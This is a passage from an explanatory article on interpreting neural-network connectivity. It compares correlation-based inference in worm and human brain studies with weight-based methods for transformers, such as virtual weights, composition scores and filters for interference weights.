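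Correlations succeeded here without recordings from the other 800 neurons. But the proof assumes that transmission is delayed and that activity is steady and asynchronous. Wakhloo and Mizera exclude networks with nonlinear collective dynamics, and this exclusion probably covers the patterns in the strongly coupled ring.

Das and Fiete suggest using a simple suppressive input to push the network far from its usual state, then recording its activity before it settles. With enough of this data, even simple correlations could give much better estimates of the wiring than sophisticated algorithms applied to the usual activity, according to a passage from their paper that Medical Xpress quotes. This method is not purely observational, because it disturbs the network.

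### A worm's wiring and its responses

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, compared the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* with how other neurons responded when they activated one. They bred worms whose neurons respond to a laser and glow when active, then stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others. Recordings from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

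Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, passed their strict test for a response. They call these pairs "functionally connected" but explain that they mean effective connections, since a response can travel along any path. The shortest wired path between the neurons in these pairs averaged 2.1 connections. Directly wired pairs were more likely to show a response, but a large fraction of them passed a separate strict test for having no response. Many other pairs passed neither test, so 6 per cent is a lower bound on the share of pairs with a response.

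Synapse counts describe only direct connections, so comparing them directly with these responses would not be a fair test. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network from its wiring diagram, using synapse counts as weights and estimating from gene expression whether each connection excites or inhibits. The simulation's predictions had a negative R², meaning they were worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Fitting the weights and signs to the measured responses, without adding any connections, improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

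Responses differed from the anatomy partly because neurons also release chemicals that diffuse to cells they do not touch. In mutant worms with a defect in this kind of signaling, responses matched the anatomy somewhat better. In 53 pairs of neurons, stimulating one produced a response in the other in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. Stimulating a neuron called RID, which has few, weak outgoing connections, activated three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond.

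The simulation's assumptions about timing and nonlinearity may also be wrong. The engineered worms moved at less than a fifth of normal speed, so their nervous systems may not have worked normally. But the finding that many wired pairs showed no response does not depend on the simulation.

The team also recorded the worms' spontaneous activity. Synapse counts predicted the correlations in this activity poorly. The simulation did better because it included indirect paths, and the measured responses did best. Predictions from the measured responses improved markedly when the team drove only the six neurons that gave the closest match, though choosing the neurons this way may make the predictions look better than they are. Still, the correlations reflected how signals spread through the network better than direct contact between neurons.

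Later work on worms has returned to inferring influences from recordings. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) covers 189 of the worm's 302 neurons, so its estimates include effects that pass through the unrecorded neurons. The paper argues that this coverage substantially reduces the resulting bias, but the coverage does not remove common input or indirect paths among the recorded neurons.

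### Whole brains

Researchers estimate the human brain's wiring with diffusion imaging, which traces bundles of nerve fibers, and its activity correlations with functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen. *Why is neural connection weight a weak predictor of correlated neural activity?* (2021) calls the match between the two surprisingly low. It suggests that a region's activity may be a poor measure of its involvement, so well-connected regions could work together without strongly correlated activity.

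Measurement is another possible explanation. In *Uncovering the invariant structural organization of the human connectome*, Pathak, Menon and Sinha (2021) used scans of 196 people, with each brain divided into 188 regions. Each connection's strength varied greatly between people, and the imaging could miss very thin connections. They divided each connection's weight by the ratio of its variance to its mean across the group, then simulated activity on the rescaled networks. The resulting correlations matched the measured ones more closely than correlations simulated with the original weights did. Both simulations used the same scans, so part of the original mismatch came from how the imaging scales connection strength.

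Diffusion imaging also does not show which way signals travel along a bundle. Kostić and Khalifa note in *Does Functional Connectivity Explain?* that blood oxygen, which is used to measure functional connectivity, changes too slowly to follow fast neural activity, and that breathing, heartbeat and head movement can create false correlations. Better scanners should therefore improve the match, but probably only up to a point. Anatomists counted individual synapses in the worm, and the counts still predicted correlations poorly. Even with perfect measurements, correlations would still reflect common input and indirect paths, which direct weights do not include.

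### Does functional connectivity explain anything?

A model can predict activity without having the right connections. In Yoon's simulations, the generalized linear model predicted spikes about 0.7 bits per spike better than a model in which every neuron fires at a constant average rate, although many of its inferred connections did not exist. The graph neural network's gain over the constant-rate model was larger, at about 0.88 bits per spike. A correlated neighbor can substitute for the true cause when predicting activity under similar conditions, but it is no longer a good substitute when someone intervenes on one of the two.

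Philosophers disagree about whether functional connectivity can explain what the brain does. Carl Craver, whom Kostić and Khalifa quote, holds that functional connectivity networks are evidence about how the brain is organized but don't explain what it does, because "the nodes aren't working parts, and the edges are only correlations". James Woodward makes the related point that no process runs along the edges of such a network for a theory to describe.

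Kostić and Khalifa reply that an explanation can rest on a network's overall pattern of connections rather than on individual edges. Even in the worm's anatomical network, no single synapse explains why signals spread efficiently. A well-known explanation is that a few long-range shortcuts join dense local clusters, which implies that signals would spread less efficiently in a regular or random network. Kostić and Khalifa argue that correlations can support explanations in a similar way. If several brain regions are active together when people reason about others' beliefs, the regions may jointly support that ability, and weaker correlations between them would go with a weaker ability.

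The analogy is incomplete because the explanation for the worm relies on signals travelling along synapses, and correlations don't carry signals. Kostić and Khalifa therefore interpret an edge as a sign that two regions contribute to the same function, and state that this does not assume any influence between them. However, an injury may have caused both the deficits and the weaker correlations that they cite as evidence. In the study of reasoning about beliefs, the regions were also strongly correlated at rest, so the correlations grouped the regions, but their activation during the task linked them to the ability. Functional connectivity may well help to explain which regions serve a common purpose, but neither side of this debate treats it as showing which regions influence each other.

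### What changes in an artificial network

Many of these obstacles disappear in an artificial network. Researchers know the weights exactly and can record every unit, and a network run without deliberate randomness gives essentially the same activations each time it receives the same input. No chemical signals bypass the wiring. Unrecorded units are a problem only in incomplete graphs, such as graphs of features.

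These advantages would not have prevented the errors Das and Fiete found, which persisted even with every cell recorded and unlimited data. In a transformer, the residual stream supplies common input to every head in a layer and carries influence between layers along many indirect paths. A linear regression can also be the wrong shape for the relationship between units several layers apart, as it was in the saturation example.

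Feedforward networks also lack a useful timing clue. They have no transmission delays, and researchers correlate their activations across inputs rather than over time, so there are no fast and slow peaks to separate. The order of the layers shows which way influence runs, but not whether that influence is direct.

Redundancy also remains, and it can defeat even an intervention. In the four-unit network of the first section, B and C both copy A. Add a unit

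F = min(1, B + C)

which ReLU units can compute. When A is 1, B and C are both 1 and so is F. Switching off B alone leaves F at 1, and so does switching off C alone, but switching off both takes F to 0. Regression already failed to divide the credit between these two copies, and a test that disables one unit at a time would find that neither matters. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons singly, and they say that studying interactions among several neurons will require stimulating them together.

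## What can be read from the weights alone?

Unlike correlations, the weights of a trained network do not depend on common input or on the choice of dataset. Anyone with the network can look them up, but it is hard to work out what they mean for the units' behavior.

### From single weights to virtual weights

Weights are easiest to read between neurons in adjacent layers of a feedforward network. If the weight from one neuron to another is −0.5, raising the first neuron's activation by 1 lowers the second neuron's summed input (before the ReLU) by 0.5.

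In a transformer, neurons in one layer affect neurons in later layers through the residual stream. A neuron's output weights determine how much it adds to each dimension of the stream, and its input weights determine how strongly it responds to each. Suppose the stream has three dimensions, P is a neuron in an early layer, and Q is a neuron in a later layer.

| Stream dimension | P's output weight | Q's input weight | Product |
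|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | −4 |

The products add up to −2, which is the virtual weight from P to Q. If P's activation rises by 1 and nothing else changes, Q's input falls by 2. A third neuron, R, has input weights of −1, 5 and 2, so the virtual weight from P to R is −2 + 0 + 2 = 0. P therefore has no direct effect on R, although R reads both dimensions that P writes to.

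The separate entries in the table mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Such a rotation would change P's and Q's individual weights but leave their virtual weight at −2.

Multiplying one layer's matrix of input weights by an earlier layer's matrix of output weights gives the virtual weight from every neuron in the earlier layer to every neuron in the later one. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, so each pair of layers has about 9.4 million virtual weights.

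Influence can also pass through an attention head. A head's value matrix compresses a token's vector into a short list of numbers, and its output matrix expands the list into a vector that the head adds to the stream. The product of these matrices, called the OV matrix, maps what the head reads to what it writes. Suppose a head between P and Q takes half of dimension 1 and writes it to dimension 2. The head turns P's output of (2, 0, 1) into (0, 1, 0), which Q reads with a weight of 3. The virtual weight of this path is 3, multiplied by how strongly the head attends to P's token.

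### Composition scores

An attention head reads and writes many directions at once, so researchers usually summarize the connection between two heads in a single number. Besides its value and output matrices, a head has a query matrix and a key matrix. It multiplies one token's vector by the query matrix and another's by the key matrix, and the match between the results determines how strongly the first token attends to the second. An earlier head can therefore change a later head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues measure each of these connections with a composition score:

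score = ‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖)

W₁ is the OV matrix of the earlier head. For values, W₂ is the OV matrix of the later head. For keys, it is the product of the later head's query and key matrices, and for queries, it is the transpose of that product. The bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if the later head reads only directions at right angles to those the earlier head writes. Two randomly oriented matrices in 768 dimensions would score about 0.04, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the score expected by chance.

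They applied the scores to a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. The highest scores linked a first-layer head to the keys of several second-layer heads. The first-layer head copies information about each token to the token after it. The second-layer heads, called induction heads, use this information to find where the current token appeared earlier and predict that the same token will follow it again. The scores were first computed with the matrices in the wrong order because of a programming error. The corrected scores still showed the connection between the first-layer head and the induction heads, but they also showed others, including those from a head that attends to the last several tokens and feeds two of the induction heads.

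*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the key scores of another two-layer model during training. In later stages, the scores between the induction heads and first-layer heads outside the circuit fell.

The scores are less useful in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested them on GPT-2 small, using a group of heads that earlier experiments had linked to one task. For example, the model should complete "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed a cup to" with "Anna". Pairs of heads known to interact on this task did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

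Merullo and colleagues then split each head's matrix into 64 components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. One component of a head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components when paired with a name-copying head in layer 9. Starting from a single known component, they recovered much of the circuit without running the model. Deleting a head's highest-scoring component usually weakened the copying head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14 per cent, so these components affect the model's behavior. But no component stood out in the connection to an induction head's keys.

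Part of the problem may be that composition scores give more weight to directions in which a matrix has large entries. Suppose a head writes to two directions of the stream, with strengths of 10 and 1. One later head reads the first direction, and another reads the second. Both also read a third, unrelated direction, and all of these reads have a strength of 1. The composition score with the earlier head is 0.70 for the first later head and 0.07 for the second, although each shares one direction with the earlier head.

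In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) propose the projection kernel, which measures how much the directions overlap and ignores strength. It gives both later heads a score of 1 out of 2. They ranked pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by composition score and by projection kernel, then checked whether the top pairs contained the 36 heads, out of 144, with known roles in the name task. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.25. Composition scores averaged 0.265, barely better than chance, and the projection kernel averaged 0.395. The projection kernel also did better on BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B (0.251 against 0.190).

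This test counts a connection as a mistake if it serves some other task, so the scores for both measures may be too low. Ignoring strength can also be wrong. In the small example, the stronger direction carries more of the signal if the head's input varies equally along both directions, but we can't tell from the weights alone whether the input varies that way.

### Where weights have the advantage

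Each weight belongs to a direct connection between two units. In the four-unit network, A and D are perfectly correlated but have no weight between them. Weights also have a direction, although in a feedforward network the order of the layers already determines it.

The sign of a weight shows whether one unit raises or lowers another's activation, whereas a correlation between them can have the wrong sign. Composition scores lack this information because they are never negative. Elhage and colleagues therefore had to examine the matrices separately to check that the induction heads attend to matching tokens rather than avoid them.

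Finally, the weights are the same on inputs that nobody has tried. An induction head's mechanism does not depend on which words usually follow which, so it should also work on text unlike the training data. Elhage and colleagues gave their model repeated sequences of random tokens, and the induction heads still found the earlier occurrences of the tokens.

### Rescaling a unit

The size of a single weight is partly arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its activation 10 times as large, and multiplying its outgoing weights by 0.1 cancels the change.

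| | Incoming weight | Constant | Activation when the input is 1 | Outgoing weight | Amount passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Rescaled | 20 | −10 | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |

Rescaling changes the weight of every connection of the neuron, but the network still computes the same function. All correlations between activations also stay the same, because computing a correlation involves dividing by the standard deviation of each activation. But a researcher who draws an edge wherever a weight is larger than 1 would include the outgoing connection in the original network and omit it in the rescaled one.

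The same change can be made to an attention head's value and output matrices without altering their product, the OV matrix. Composition scores use only that product, so they don't change either. For neurons, researchers can multiply each weight by the standard deviation of the activation it carries, but this requires data. They can also use the product of the weights along a path through the neuron, which is 6 in both rows.

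An early method used products of this kind to find inputs whose joint effect on a network's output goes beyond the sum of their separate effects. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) observed that such an interaction can arise only where paths from both inputs meet at a nonlinear unit. Ignoring the signs of the weights, they take the smaller of each first-layer unit's weights from the two inputs and multiply it by the total strength of the paths from that unit to the output. They then add up the results.

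One study trained networks on data from ten formulas with known interactions, using a penalty that discouraged unnecessary weights. It then used the weights to rank pairs of inputs. An interacting pair ranked above a non-interacting pair 92 per cent of the time on average, compared with 87 per cent for Additive Groves, a slower method that tests each pair by fitting decision trees with and without an interaction.

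The method ignores constants, so it can give a positive interaction strength even when two effects simply add. In the four-unit network, with inputs B and C and output D = max(0, B + C − 1), the strength is 1, which matches the formula in the first section. If the constant is 0 instead of −1, the strength is still 1, even though D = B + C for all inputs of 0 or 1.

### Nonlinearities and normalization

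A constant can also stop a large weight from having any effect. The unit max(0, 3x − 5) has a weight of 3 from x, but if x is always between 0 and 1, the unit is never active. To tell whether x ever exceeds 5/3, we need to know something about the inputs, or at least the range of the unit that produces x.

Researchers can't multiply weights all the way through an MLP layer. Virtual weights exactly describe the connection from one neuron's output to another's input, but how much of a change passes through the second neuron depends on its current input. Elhage and colleagues therefore restricted their analysis to models without MLP layers, although these layers contain two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

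Transformers also normalize the residual stream before it enters each layer. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the token's vector, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a fixed scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues show that everything except the division can be absorbed into the neighboring weights. The division scales all virtual weights into a layer by the same factor, which changes from token to token. If the standard deviation is 4, a small increase in P lowers Q's input by 0.5 per unit instead of 2. If it is 10, the effect is 0.2 per unit. These figures ignore P's own effect on the normalization.

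The factor is always positive, so it does not change the sign of a virtual weight or the ratio between two weights into the same layer on the same token. But it makes paths through different layers hard to compare. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) handles this by fixing the scale at its average over a dataset when it estimates the direct effect of one head on another, so the estimate is no longer based on weights alone.

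### Attention and the skip-trigram dispute

Attention changes which connections exist on a given input. P has a virtual weight to Q of −2 through the residual stream and 3 through the attention head between them. If the head gives a fraction a of its attention to P's own token, the total weight is −2 + 3a. The total is −2 when the head attends only to other tokens and 1 when it attends only to P's token, so the same weights can make P lower or raise Q.

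An attention head divides each token's fixed amount of attention among that token and earlier ones. It computes a score for each, raises e to the power of that score, and divides the result by the sum of all the results. A token with a score of 5 gets 99.3 per cent of the attention if the only other token has a score of 0, and 0.7 per cent if the other token has a score of 10.

Researchers have disagreed about how much can be read from the weights alone, even in the simplest transformers. Elhage and colleagues claimed that a model with one attention layer and no MLP layers is a combination of two kinds of table, both readable from its weights. One lists which tokens tend to follow each token, and the other lists skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current token together make some next token more likely, as in "keep … in mind". For each head, one matrix product gives the attention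 score between every earlier and current token, and another gives the effect of every earlier token on the prediction.

These tables revealed errors that few people would think to test for. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must do the same for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its effect on the next token depends only on the earlier token, "keep". The current token just changes how strongly the head attends to "keep". *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes the same limitation, which prevents a single head from separating skip-trigrams that share an earlier token. A model can overcome this limitation by combining several heads, so a table for one head may be misleading about the model's final prediction.

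Critics objected that a one-layer model can do things that no set of skip-trigrams can, because tokens compete for attention. Suppose a text begins with "red" or "blue", then has "cat" or "dog", then "is", and the next word should be "yes" after "red cat" and "blue dog" but "no" after "red dog" and "blue cat". This is exclusive-or again, so adding up separate contributions from each word cannot solve the task.

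Two attention heads can together make a prediction depend on a combination of words, even when adding up the tables read from their weights shows no effect. For example, one head attends almost entirely to "blue" if it is present, and then adds nothing to the prediction. Otherwise it attends to the animal, and adds "yes" for "cat" and "no" for "dog". The second head does the same with "red" in place of "blue" and the two answers swapped. "Cat" therefore always determines the answer once the color is known, giving "yes" with "red" and "no" with "blue". Adding the two tables hides this, because "cat … is yes" in the first cancels "cat … is no" in the second.

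The tables also contain the score for "blue", so anyone who takes the competition into account can work out what the heads do. Elhage and colleagues had noted that attention depends on all the tokens present, and that a head may have a weight of zero because another head already does the job. Still, the critics are right that the model is not equivalent to a list of independent skip-trigrams. The tables describe what each head would do if it attended to a given token, but whether it attends to that token depends on the other tokens in the text.

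Given an input, the weights determine everything the model does. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes "Weight Oracles", language models trained to read the raw weights of small transformers. The oracles simulated those transformers with up to 99 per cent accuracy on examples held back from training, using ordinary code for the steps that involve no weights. But simulating a network on a particular input is a way of running it, and does not give a general description of which units interact.

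### Describing features from weights

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tested how far weights can go in describing the features of real language models. Their method, WeightLens, uses transcoders, whose features each have an input direction and an output direction. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is

activation of the earlier feature × (its output direction · the later feature's input direction)

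if normalization is ignored. The second factor is a virtual weight and does not depend on the input. WeightLens works through the layers in order and describes each feature by the tokens that activate it:

1. It compares the feature's input direction with the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary, and keeps tokens whose match is at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above average, depending on the model. It can also list the tokens that the feature's output direction makes more likely.
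2. It computes the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers, keeps those more than 3 standard deviations from the average, and adds the tokens that describe those features to the list of candidates.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token by itself and discards any that do not activate the feature.

Because of the last step, WeightLens does not rely on weights alone, although it needs no dataset. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also uses weights to describe features without a dataset, and checks the predicted effects by ablation.

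Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared their descriptions with two sets based on activations, one from the website Neuronpedia and one from the MaxAct* method. In both, a language model summarizes the texts that activate a feature most strongly. The table gives averages, on a scale from 0 to 1, over ten layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B model.

| Measure | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|
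| Clarity: text written to fit the description activates the feature | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness: the feature is more active on text that fits than on random text | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity: the feature is active only on text that fits | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness: changing the feature changes the model's output as described | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

WeightLens was better at finding tokens that activate a feature, but it missed more of the other contexts in which the feature is active. It found validated descriptions for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 small, but only 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. The activation-based descriptions also tended to be poor for features without a validated description, so some of these features are probably hard to describe by any method.

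A feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B shows why the validation step is necessary. It responds to the word "all", but the tokens that best match its input direction are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. It also has a strong virtual weight from a layer 18 feature that responds to "all". That weight was informative, and the same connection appeared when the team traced the model's computation on a prompt.

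Validation can also reject a relevant token. For example, a feature in layer 3 is active on Python code for drawing charts and has a strong virtual weight from a feature for words such as "plots". The word "plots" by itself does not activate the layer 3 feature, so WeightLens discards the word. The weights show a plausible connection, but only running the model on longer text could show whether it matters.

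Golimblevskaia and colleagues call weight-based connections "particularly noisy" in the middle layers, where many features are active only in specific contexts. In Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 was the hardest to interpret from weights. The share of features with validated descriptions fell in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama but not in GPT-2. The team suspects the cause is how the two newer models encode a token's position, which adds further nonlinearities. Some of the noise may also come from interference weights, which superposition creates between unrelated features.

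## Why do large weights join units that never affect each other?

Superposition makes feature directions overlap, which creates virtual weights between features whether or not those weights are useful. Virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to what the network does on its data are called interference weights.

### Five features in two dimensions

In a simple example, a network only has to copy each of five features to its own unit. An earlier layer writes the features to a two-dimensional stream, in directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and each unit in a later layer reads along its own feature's direction. Five weights of 1 would be enough, but the virtual weight from a feature to a unit is the cosine of the angle between their directions, so the other twenty weights are not zero.

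| Angle between feature and unit | Virtual weight | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (the feature's own unit) | 1 | 5 |
| 72° | 0.31 | 10 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 10 |

Suppose each unit adds a constant of −0.31 and applies the ReLU. If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, unit 1 outputs 0.69 and the other four units output 0. Deleting all twenty unwanted weights would not change this. So if the features always occur one at a time, these weights have no effect, even though half of them are nearly as large as the intended ones.

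These weights do matter when features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both active, unit 1 receives 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12 and wrongly stays off. If features 2 and 5 are active, unit 1 receives 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31 and wrongly turns on. Such spurious activations become more likely as the overlap between two directions becomes more positive, according to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026).

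### A toy model with a known answer

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the same situation on a larger scale. Their network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is active on 2 per cent of inputs. The virtual weights from the original features to the reconstructed ones are the 10,000 entries of U = WᵀW. Only the 100 that connect a feature to its own reconstruction are useful for the task.

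The bottleneck prevents the other 9,900 weights from all being zero. If the 100 intended weights were all 1, the squares of all 10,000 weights would have to add up to at least 100²/20 = 500, because U passes through only 20 dimensions. The intended weights contribute 100, so the others must contribute at least 400, which gives them a typical (root-mean-square) size of at least 0.2.

Olah and colleagues offer two definitions of interference. In the first, interference is the difference between the observed weights and ideal weights, roughly those the model would have without the bottleneck. In the second, a virtual weight is real, rather than interference, if removing it alone noticeably increases the loss, the error that training reduces. The two definitions can give different results. If the ideal weight is 1 but the trained model has 0.7, the missing 0.3 is interference by the first definition,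 while the whole weight is real by the second.

They also retrained the model from a different random starting point. The intended weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights of one model were unrelated to those of the other. Researchers had seen a similar pattern when they compared two language models, an early hint that real networks contain interference weights.

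A variant of the toy model helps explain why large weights can join features that are never active together. It has two sets of 100 features, and each input activates two features from one set and none from the other. After training, the weights between the sets varied more than the weights within a set, and some were very large and negative. Overlap between features that never occur together does not raise the loss, so training does nothing to remove it.

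Interference weights are real connections, and they would take effect if an input activated an unusual combination of features. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. They think AI alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced.

### Correcting weights with activations

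If features that never occur together cannot affect each other, data on which features are active at the same time should help to identify interference. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, multiply each virtual weight by a statistic of this kind. Write V for the virtual weight from a source feature to a target feature, s and t for their activations, and E for an average over many tokens. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is

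ERA = V × E[s, counted only where t > 0]

This is the average amount that the source adds to the target's input while the target is active, with all other tokens counted as zero. The measure comes from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Ameisen and colleagues add a target-weighted version (TWERA), which gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active, because weak activations are often hard to interpret:

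TWERA = V × E[s × t] / E[t]

Both scores multiply a structural quantity by a functional one, so each is zero if either of its factors is zero. Suppose there are four sources and one target, which is active on 10 of 100 tokens, always with a strength of 1.

| Source | Virtual weight | Source's activation while the target is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0.5 | 2 on eight tokens, 0 on two | 0.08 | 0.8 |
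| M | 0.05 | 20 on all ten tokens | 0.1 | 1 |
| N | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

K has a large positive weight, but whenever it is active, the target's other inputs keep the target off. Both scores remove this connection, as intended. They also rank M above L, although M's weight is ten times smaller. If M's activation is also 20 on the other 90 tokens, M adds 1 to the target's input on every token, so it cannot explain why the target is active on only some of them. Being active together with the target is therefore not enough to show that a connection matters.

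N is an example of the opposite error, in which the scores miss an important weight. Suppose N is active on tokens where the target would otherwise turn on, and keeps it off. Both scores are zero because N and the target are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA handles inhibition badly. They also found that it gave high scores to many connections with extremely small virtual weights, so it does more than filter out interference. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that the scores depend on the dataset used to compute them, and so lack one of the main advantages of weights.

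Even so, the correction can be useful. Ameisen and colleagues applied it to an 18-layer language model whose MLP layers they had replaced with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can write to the outputs of several layers. One feature makes the model more likely to name a game. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to apparently unrelated features. When they ranked the connections by TWERA instead, many of the unrelated features dropped out, while a feature for ultimate frisbee and another for naming games remained near the top.

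Ameisen and colleagues then examined all the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. Most small weights joined features that were never active together. More surprisingly, so did a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, those above the 99.9999th percentile. They say this suggests interference but does not prove it, since a larger sample might include rare tokens on which the features are active together. They do not draw the same inference from large negative weights, because these may be what prevents two features from being active together.

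### The graph for addition

Another way to reduce interference is to study fewer features without changing the weights. Ameisen and colleagues gave their models 10,000 addition problems, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only features active on at least 10 of the problems. In the 18-layer model this left 2,931 features.

Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. Some features detect one of the numbers to be added, such as a number ending in 6. They feed "lookup table" features, such as one that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. That feature feeds others that represent sums ending in 5. Other features represent the approximate size of the sum, and the model combines the two kinds of information to get the answer.

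The intermediate features are necessary because a single unit can't recognize a sum directly from its parts. Suppose that a unit's input f(a, b) is one contribution from the first number plus another from the second, plus a constant. Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

since both sides contain the same four contributions. If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive as well, so the unit also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No direct weights from the numbers to a "sum is 5" unit could avoid this error.

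The addition graph combines structural and functional evidence differently from ERA, using activations only to choose which features to include. The advantage is that weights keep their sign and size, so inhibition remains visible. But the filter is applied to each feature separately. Two features can each be active on ten addition problems without ever being active on the same one, so the graph may still contain interference weights.

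### Comparing the filters

To test such filters, researchers need a network whose real connections they know. In the first toy model, keeping only the largest weights would easily identify the intended ones. This is harder in real networks. Shi and colleagues point out that for one feature of a one-layer language model, intended and interference weights overlap in size.

Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder toy model with the same overlap. It has to compute

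y = ReLU(Ax + v)

for 128 features while compressing them into 16 dimensions. The matrix A connects features only within eight blocks of 16, and only about one in ten of the possible connections within a block exists. On average, about 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights should therefore be nonzero. Their sizes are random numbers between 0 and 1, so many real weights are small.

Olah and colleagues compared four ways of ranking virtual weights that need little compute: raw size, ERA, TWERA, and how often the two features are active together. For this test, a weight counted as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. Counting the real weights each ranking found treats crucial and trivial connections alike, so they also added up the loss effects of those weights. The rankings looked much more promising by this measure, which suggests that the real weights they missed were mostly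 unimportant. Olah and colleagues describe the note as preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

Researchers rank weights using measures that take little compute because removing every weight one at a time is impractical for a large model. A transcoder with 10 million features has up to 100 trillion feature pairs. Removing weights one at a time can also miss joint effects, just as switching off B or C alone had no effect on F = min(1, B + C).

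*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by learning the ranking. The method gives every weight a score that starts at zero. At each training step, it picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k weights with the highest scores, suppresses the rest and measures the loss. It then adjusts all the scores to reduce the loss. Because k changes from step to step, the scores come to rank the weights from most to least useful, and a researcher can use the same ranking to keep any number of weights.

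They rebuilt the harder toy model but fixed the compressing matrix instead of training it. At finding the nonzero entries of A, their method was far better than the four rankings that take little compute. Expected Gradients, an existing method that estimates each weight's importance from the slope of the loss while the weights are partly removed, did best at this task. But only the learned ranking also sorted the interference weights by how much harm they did. When Arora and colleagues kept only the weights it ranked highest, the loss fell below that of the complete network.

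This is good evidence that filtering can remove harmful connections and keep useful ones. However, unlike the low-compute rankings, the method trains on the same kind of loss that the final test measures. The network is also tiny compared with a language model, with only 16,384 virtual weights.

Calculating the ideal weights with compressed sensing, instead of ranking the observed ones, may not work. Compressed sensing can recover a long list of numbers from a few sums of them, provided that most of the numbers are zero, but Olah and colleagues doubt that superposed weights are sums. Suppose that two features share one dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative values, and that the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding the two features' separate weights would give 4.

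### Every virtual weight in a small language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on real text and computer code. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. It has no normalization, so its virtual weights do not need rescaling from token to token. The team replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added the transcoder's errors back separately to keep the outputs the same.

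They then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions in the text, features and logits. A logit is the score the model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to logit | 21.0 |
| Current token or position to feature | 21.0 |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 |
| Attended token or position to logit, through each of four heads | 83.9 |
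| Attended token or position to feature, through each of four heads | 83.9 |
| Two tokens or positions to their attention score, in each of four heads | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters. Turner and colleagues measured each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. For a weight w to a logit, this is

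effectiveness = ½ w² × E[s²p(1 − p)]

where s is the source's activation and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. The formula shows how a large weight can be ineffective. Suppose that s is 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.0000045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, about 18,000 times as much.

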